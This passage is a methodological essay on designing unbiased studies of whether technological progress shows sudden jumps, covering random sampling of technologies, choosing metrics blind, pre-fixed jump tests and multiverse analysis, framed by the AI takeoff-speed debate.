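The researchers would first have to define the population they want to learn about, such as every function that people in industrial countries bought tools to perform between 1850 and 2020. They would then need a sampling frame, the list from which they draw their cases. Sempere used Wikipedia's list of histories of technology, but its entries range from single products to whole industries and include perpetual motion machines, so a percentage of that list is hard to interpret.

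The 1,757 patent domains of Singh and colleagues would be a better starting point, since they contain 97.14% of all US patents. Each domain consists of inventions that perform the same function using the same knowledge and scientific principles, so studying domains separately would hide jumps between them, such as the one from chemical to nuclear explosives. Researchers could avoid this by grouping the domains that serve the same function and drawing functions at random. They would also need a second list for technologies that inventors rarely patent, such as secret weapons.

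If the researchers drew 200 functions and found a jump in 20, they could estimate the true rate at about 6% to 15%. If every function had an equal chance of being drawn, umbrellas would count as much as power stations. Christiano's claim is about fields that receive a lot of money and effort, so the researchers should also publish a result weighted by spending.

### Choosing metrics before seeing the data

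The people who choose the metrics should not have seen the data, and they should choose from what buyers and engineers cared about at the time. This responds to the objection in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that progress may look gradual only after people know what to graph. For each function, two readers could go through catalogues, trade journals and purchase contracts from before a randomly chosen year and count how often each quality is mentioned. The most frequently mentioned quality would be the main metric, and the next four would go into a secondary analysis. Counting is safer than judgement because readers already know about nuclear weapons, and that knowledge alone might bias their judgement for or against energy per kilogram as a metric for explosives.

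The choice of metric also has to include the source of the figures. AI Impacts points out that even "cotton ginned per day by users" is not fully specific. A complete definition might also require the figure to appear in a source that the researchers can find within one day of searching online. A fixed search time also helps because people tend to stop looking once a graph has the shape they expected.

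### Fixing the test and counting the gaps

The researchers also have to define a jump in advance. They could keep AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, name the curve they will fit, and require the new point to be at least three times as far from the trend as earlier points typically were. AI Impacts let a researcher judge whether an apparent jump was noise. That was reasonable in an exploratory project, but here it would let somebody decide what counts as a jump after seeing the graph.

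Researchers should then try the rule on artificial data built to show smooth progress. M'Hamdi and Jeong found that nearly 78% of advances in electronic components lasted a single year. They write that this result still needs such a comparison, and they acknowledge that their running record creates steps by itself. If 78% of advances also lasted a single year in data with steady growth and realistic noise, the figure would not be evidence of sudden progress.

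Many of the functions will have too little data, and leaving them out would bring back the bias that the random draw was meant to remove. Suppose 80 of the 200 have a usable series and eight of those, or 10%, contain a jump. The rate for the whole sample could be anywhere from 4%, if none of the other 120 had a jump, to 64%, if all of them did.

A second random draw would narrow this range. The researchers could pick 30 of the 120 and spend much longer on each, reconstructing prices and performance from archives. If nine of the 30 turned out to have a jump, the estimate for the whole sample would be

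(8 + 0.30 × 120) / 200 = 22%

or more than twice the rate among the easy cases. If only three did, the estimate would stay at 10%, and it would be fair to conclude that the availability of data had not made much difference.

### How much ten smooth graphs can prove

If a share p of technologies have had a jump, and an advocate picks n of them without regard to smoothness, the chance that all n are smooth is

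(1 − p)ⁿ

If 24% of examples have jumps, which is Sempere's rough figure, ten unselected examples would all be smooth about 6% of the time. If only 5% do, the figure Shah used as an illustration, they would all be smooth about 60% of the time. Ten smooth graphs therefore suggest selection only when jumps are common. An advocate who shows only smooth graphs will always produce ten smooth ones, so that result is about 16 times as likely with selection as without it at the 24% rate, but only 1.7 times as likely at the 5% rate.

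The difficulty is that the rate of jumps is itself in dispute, so a reader has to judge the rate and the selection together. Suppose the reader thinks 5% and 24% are equally plausible. If the ten graphs are certainly unselected, they favour the lower rate by about 9 to 1. If somebody certainly chose them for their smoothness, they favour neither. With an even chance of selection, the ratio is

(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.06) ≈ 1.5

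Even a 50% chance that someone selected the graphs removes most of their value as evidence, so a critic doesn't have to prove selection. More graphs of the same kind would not help much. A gradualist could recover the lost value by letting someone else pick the ten graphs at random.

The calculation also assumes that the ten cases are independent. Ten chemicals made by the same few companies with similar equipment might amount to only three independent cases. Even if the rate of jumps were 24%, three unselected cases would all be smooth 44% of the time.

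### When one technology has several metrics

An advocate who can also choose the metric has a much easier task. Suppose only a fifth of the possible metrics look smooth. The chance that at least one of five independent metrics does is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

Someone who went through 15 technologies in this way could expect to find a smooth graph for about ten of them, even though four out of five metrics were not smooth. Metrics of the same technology usually overlap, which reduces the effect. If the five metrics behaved like two independent ones, the chance of finding a smooth graph for a given technology would be 36%. Readers can't judge a smooth graph properly without knowing how many others its author looked at.

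Psychologists face the same problem with their own data. Their remedy is to run every reasonable version of an analysis and publish all the results, which Steegen and colleagues (2016) call a multiverse analysis. They applied it to an earlier study of 275 women, which reported that on fertile days single women were less religious and women in relationships were more religious. The original researchers had to decide, among other things, which days to count as fertile and whether a woman who was dating counted as single. Steegen and colleagues found 120 consistent combinations of such choices, and only seven gave a statistically significant result.

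*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) develops a closely related method, which plots the results of all reasonable specifications in order of size and shows underneath which choices produced each one. A specification counts as reasonable if it fits the theory, is statistically valid and does not duplicate another. The main example is a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Most of the 1,728 specifications pointed in that direction, but only 37 were statistically significant.

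For one technology, researchers might choose among four metrics, two curves, three starting dates, and either the best product or the average one, which makes 48 specifications. If six of them show a jump, a critic could publish only those six graphs and a gradualist only the other 42, and every graph would be accurate. Publishing all 48 would be more useful because it shows which choice the result depends on. If all six jumps use the same metric, the two sides can argue about whether that metric matters. If all six use a straight line, they can argue about whether anyone at the time would have expected linear progress.

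The 42 metrics should not settle the question just because they outnumber the others, since an analyst can add near-copies of a metric to either side. When AI Impacts already knew that a metric had a jump, it left out near-copies of that metric, much as Simonsohn and colleagues drop redundant specifications.

To test all the hurricane results together, Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names among the storms many times and ran every specification on each shuffled set. This showed how often chance alone would produce results like theirs. Shuffling a technology's yearly gains wouldn't work as a test for jumps, because the largest gain would still be there in a different year. Researchers could instead generate smooth artificial series with the same average growth, noise and missing years as the real data. They would have to leave out the largest gain when estimating the noise, or a real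 jump would make the artificial data look rough too.

*Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) warns that analysts can also cheat with a multiverse by selectively adding or leaving out paths, and proposes collecting the choices from many people instead. In a study of technological progress, gradualists and critics could both submit specifications before anyone sees the data. They might not agree on a common set, but each side could check whether its conclusion held across its own specifications.

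### Comparing gradualists' examples with a random sample

The charge against gradualists is that their examples are smoother than technology in general, and this can be tested directly. Researchers would list every technology that a fixed set of published arguments cites as smooth, draw a random sample of the same size, and have people score both groups without knowing which is which. If p₁ and p₂ are the true shares with a jump and p̄ is their average, the number of cases needed in each group is

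n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constants give the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Researchers would need about 62 cases in each group to tell 10% from 30%, and about 435 in each to tell 5% from 10%.

Gradualists may not have published 62 different examples. Suppose they have published only 20, and a very large random sample has already put the general rate of jumps at 30%. If gradualists' examples had the same rate, two or fewer jumps would appear among the 20 less than 4% of the time. But if their true rate were 10%, so few jumps would appear only 68% of the time, and the test would miss the difference the other 32%. Failing to find a difference with 20 examples would therefore be weak evidence that nobody had selected them.

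### Metrics that people stopped using

A metric can disappear from the record because it stopped being smooth. Researchers could test for this by listing the metrics that trade journals printed in 1960, for example, and following all of them forward, including those the journals later dropped. Suppose 60 of 100 listed metrics are still in use, and six of those 60 have had a jump. If 16 of the other 40 also had a jump, the true rate is 22%, but researchers who looked only at the surviving metrics would find 10%.

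The reason each metric was dropped matters as much as the number dropped. A journal might stop printing the speed of the fastest propeller airliner because jets have replaced propeller planes, which would suggest a jump in the speed of air travel. It might also drop a metric because progress had stalled, because every product had reached the maximum score or because the publisher wanted to save a page. Researchers should count metrics dropped after a stall separately from those dropped after a jump, because a stall is not a discontinuity.

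Another test is to compare each metric's smoothness before and after it was first published. If analysts choose metrics because they have happened to be smooth, those metrics should be less smooth after publication. In the extreme case where smoothness is pure luck and a fifth of metrics look smooth in any decade, every chosen metric would be smooth in the decade before publication, but only one in five would be smooth in the decade after. If smoothness is a lasting property of the technology, there should be little change. This is an out-of-sample test that uses old data, so researchers would not have to wait for new forecasts to come due. They would still have to find the metrics in publications of the time, because a list compiled today would favour those that stayed smooth.

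### Applying the same tests to examples of jumps

Critics can search too, and someone who looks through enough metrics will probably find a jump in one of them. In lighting, for example, a critic could pick the record for the most intense artificial light. AI Impacts found that this record jumped by about 1,000 years with argon flashes, single-use devices in which an explosion makes argon gas glow. Readers who went through old lamp catalogues would be unlikely to choose that metric, because people lighting a room care much more about a lamp's cost and efficiency.

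Poor data can create a false jump or hide a real one. AI Impacts estimates that Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was a jump of 10 to 25 years in the amount of cotton one person could gin in a day. Innovations of 1747 and 1788 each look like jumps of over a thousand years on that metric, but AI Impacts thinks its limited knowledge of early machines could easily explain them. Its finding that AlexNet was not a jump in image recognition rests on only two years of earlier competition results. Any minimum requirement for earlier data should apply equally to cases that help the gradualist and cases that help the critic.

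Yudkowsky's examples should therefore go through the same procedure as solar panels and batteries. Readers would choose metrics for flying machines from publications from before the Wright brothers flew, and metrics for Go programs from publications from before AlphaGo. Some of the jumps would probably still appear, including the jump in energy per unit of weight with nuclear weapons.

### Selection or a real cause?

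If 10% of gradualists' examples contained a jump, compared with 30% of a random sample, the examples would be unrepresentative, but gradualists would not necessarily have chosen them for their smoothness. They may have picked crowded industries because they consider AI a crowded industry. If competition makes progress smooth, such examples are a fair guide to other crowded fields.

A random sample drawn only from crowded fields would help here. If 10% of those fields also had a jump, the gradualists would have picked typical ones, and the critic should object that they applied the lesson too widely. If 25% did, the gradualists would have picked unusually smooth ones.

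A harder problem is that industries with more competition also tend to keep better records, and so are the ones with graphs. Researchers can separate the two explanations only by finding competitive industries with poor records or less competitive ones with good records. The table shows invented rates of jumps under three explanations.

| Type of field and data | Only selection | Only a real effect of crowding | Both |
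|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded field, series already published | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Crowded field, series reconstructed from archives | 25% | 5% | 15% |
| Neglected field, series already published | 5% | 25% | 15% |
| Neglected field, series reconstructed from archives | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The top and bottom rows are the same in every column, so comparing famous industries with obscure ones would not show why they differ. The middle rows vary across the columns. Software is a good candidate for the second row because it is crowded but has few reliable long series. The third row might include hobbies in which a few enthusiasts have kept careful records for decades.

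Researchers should measure crowding before the period they study, for example by counting firms or patents. Otherwise they could confuse cause and effect, because companies may prefer to invest where progress is already predictable. It would also help to follow one metric through a change in the amount of effort, such as the end of a government programme or the expiry of an important patent. Ideally, the kind of product and the method of measurement would stay the same. The record for crossing the Atlantic doesn't meet that condition because aircraft replaced ships.

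M'Hamdi and Jeong provide some indirect evidence on crowding. They tried to predict which of 204 specifications of electronic components would advance in a given year, first from each specification's own history and then with twenty more indicators, including competition among manufacturers. They scored the forecasts by the chance that a model ranks a year with an advance above a year without one. The extra indicators made the forecasts worse in 15 of 19 test years and lowered the score by 0.042 on average. This doesn't support the idea that competition among suppliers predicts when an advance will come. But manufacturers' shares were based on catalogue listings instead of sales, all twenty indicators were added at once, and an "advance" was a gain of about 26%, which is usually much smaller than a ten-year jump in a fast-moving field.

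### What existing studies have done

| Step | Closest attempt | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw from a defined population | Sempere's 50 technologies from Wikipedia | A clear population and comparable units |
| Metrics chosen without seeing the data | None | The whole step |
| Test for a jump fixed in advance | AI Impacts' published method | Consistent rules from the start, and a fixed rule for noise |
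| Report on every series | Farmer and Lafond; M'Hamdi and Jeong | Technologies that never had a series |
| Every reasonable metric and curve | AI Impacts, with several metrics in some areas | A full set of specifications for each technology |
| Gradualists' examples against a random sample | None | The whole step |
| Search for abandoned metrics | None | The whole step |
| Same test for suggested jumps | AI Impacts | Metrics chosen without regard to likely jumps |
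| Selection separated from crowding | None | The whole step |

The partial attempts are still useful. AI Impacts says it followed no formal procedure for selecting cases because it wanted to learn how easy large jumps are to find, rather than how common they are. It also published a list of the suggestions it did not use. Its methods varied between 2015 and 2019, and its researchers tried to make them consistent across all the cases in 2019, after they had seen much of the data.

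Farmer and Lafond say they chose cost series mainly by availability. When they had two series for the same technology, they kept one based on its quality and length. They also reported the growth rate and noise of each of the 13 technologies they dropped, so readers can check how dropping them affected the results.

M'Hamdi and Jeong report how many cases they lost at each stage. They began with 907 combinations of a component type and a specification. Of these, 661 had enough records, 722 had changed by at least 41%, and 556 met both conditions. A further review of what each specification meant left 206, and they later withheld two with faulty measurements. This is close to the reporting that a full study would need, but requiring a minimum change removes flat series before anyone tests them. The 78% figure comes from a separate set of 29 specifications that they picked by hand. They also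 ran what amounts to a small multiverse analysis by varying one choice, the size of gain that counts as an advance, from about 12% to a doubling. The share of single-year advances stayed between 72% and 83%.

The easiest of the missing steps would be to take Sempere's fifty technologies and have people who have not seen the data choose a metric for each from old catalogues and journals. Fifty cases with usable data would be enough to distinguish a 5% rate of jumps from a 24% rate. A rule, set in advance, of favouring the higher rate if seven or more of the fifty showed jumps would give the wrong answer about 1% of the time if the true rate were 5%, and about 3% of the time if it were 24%.
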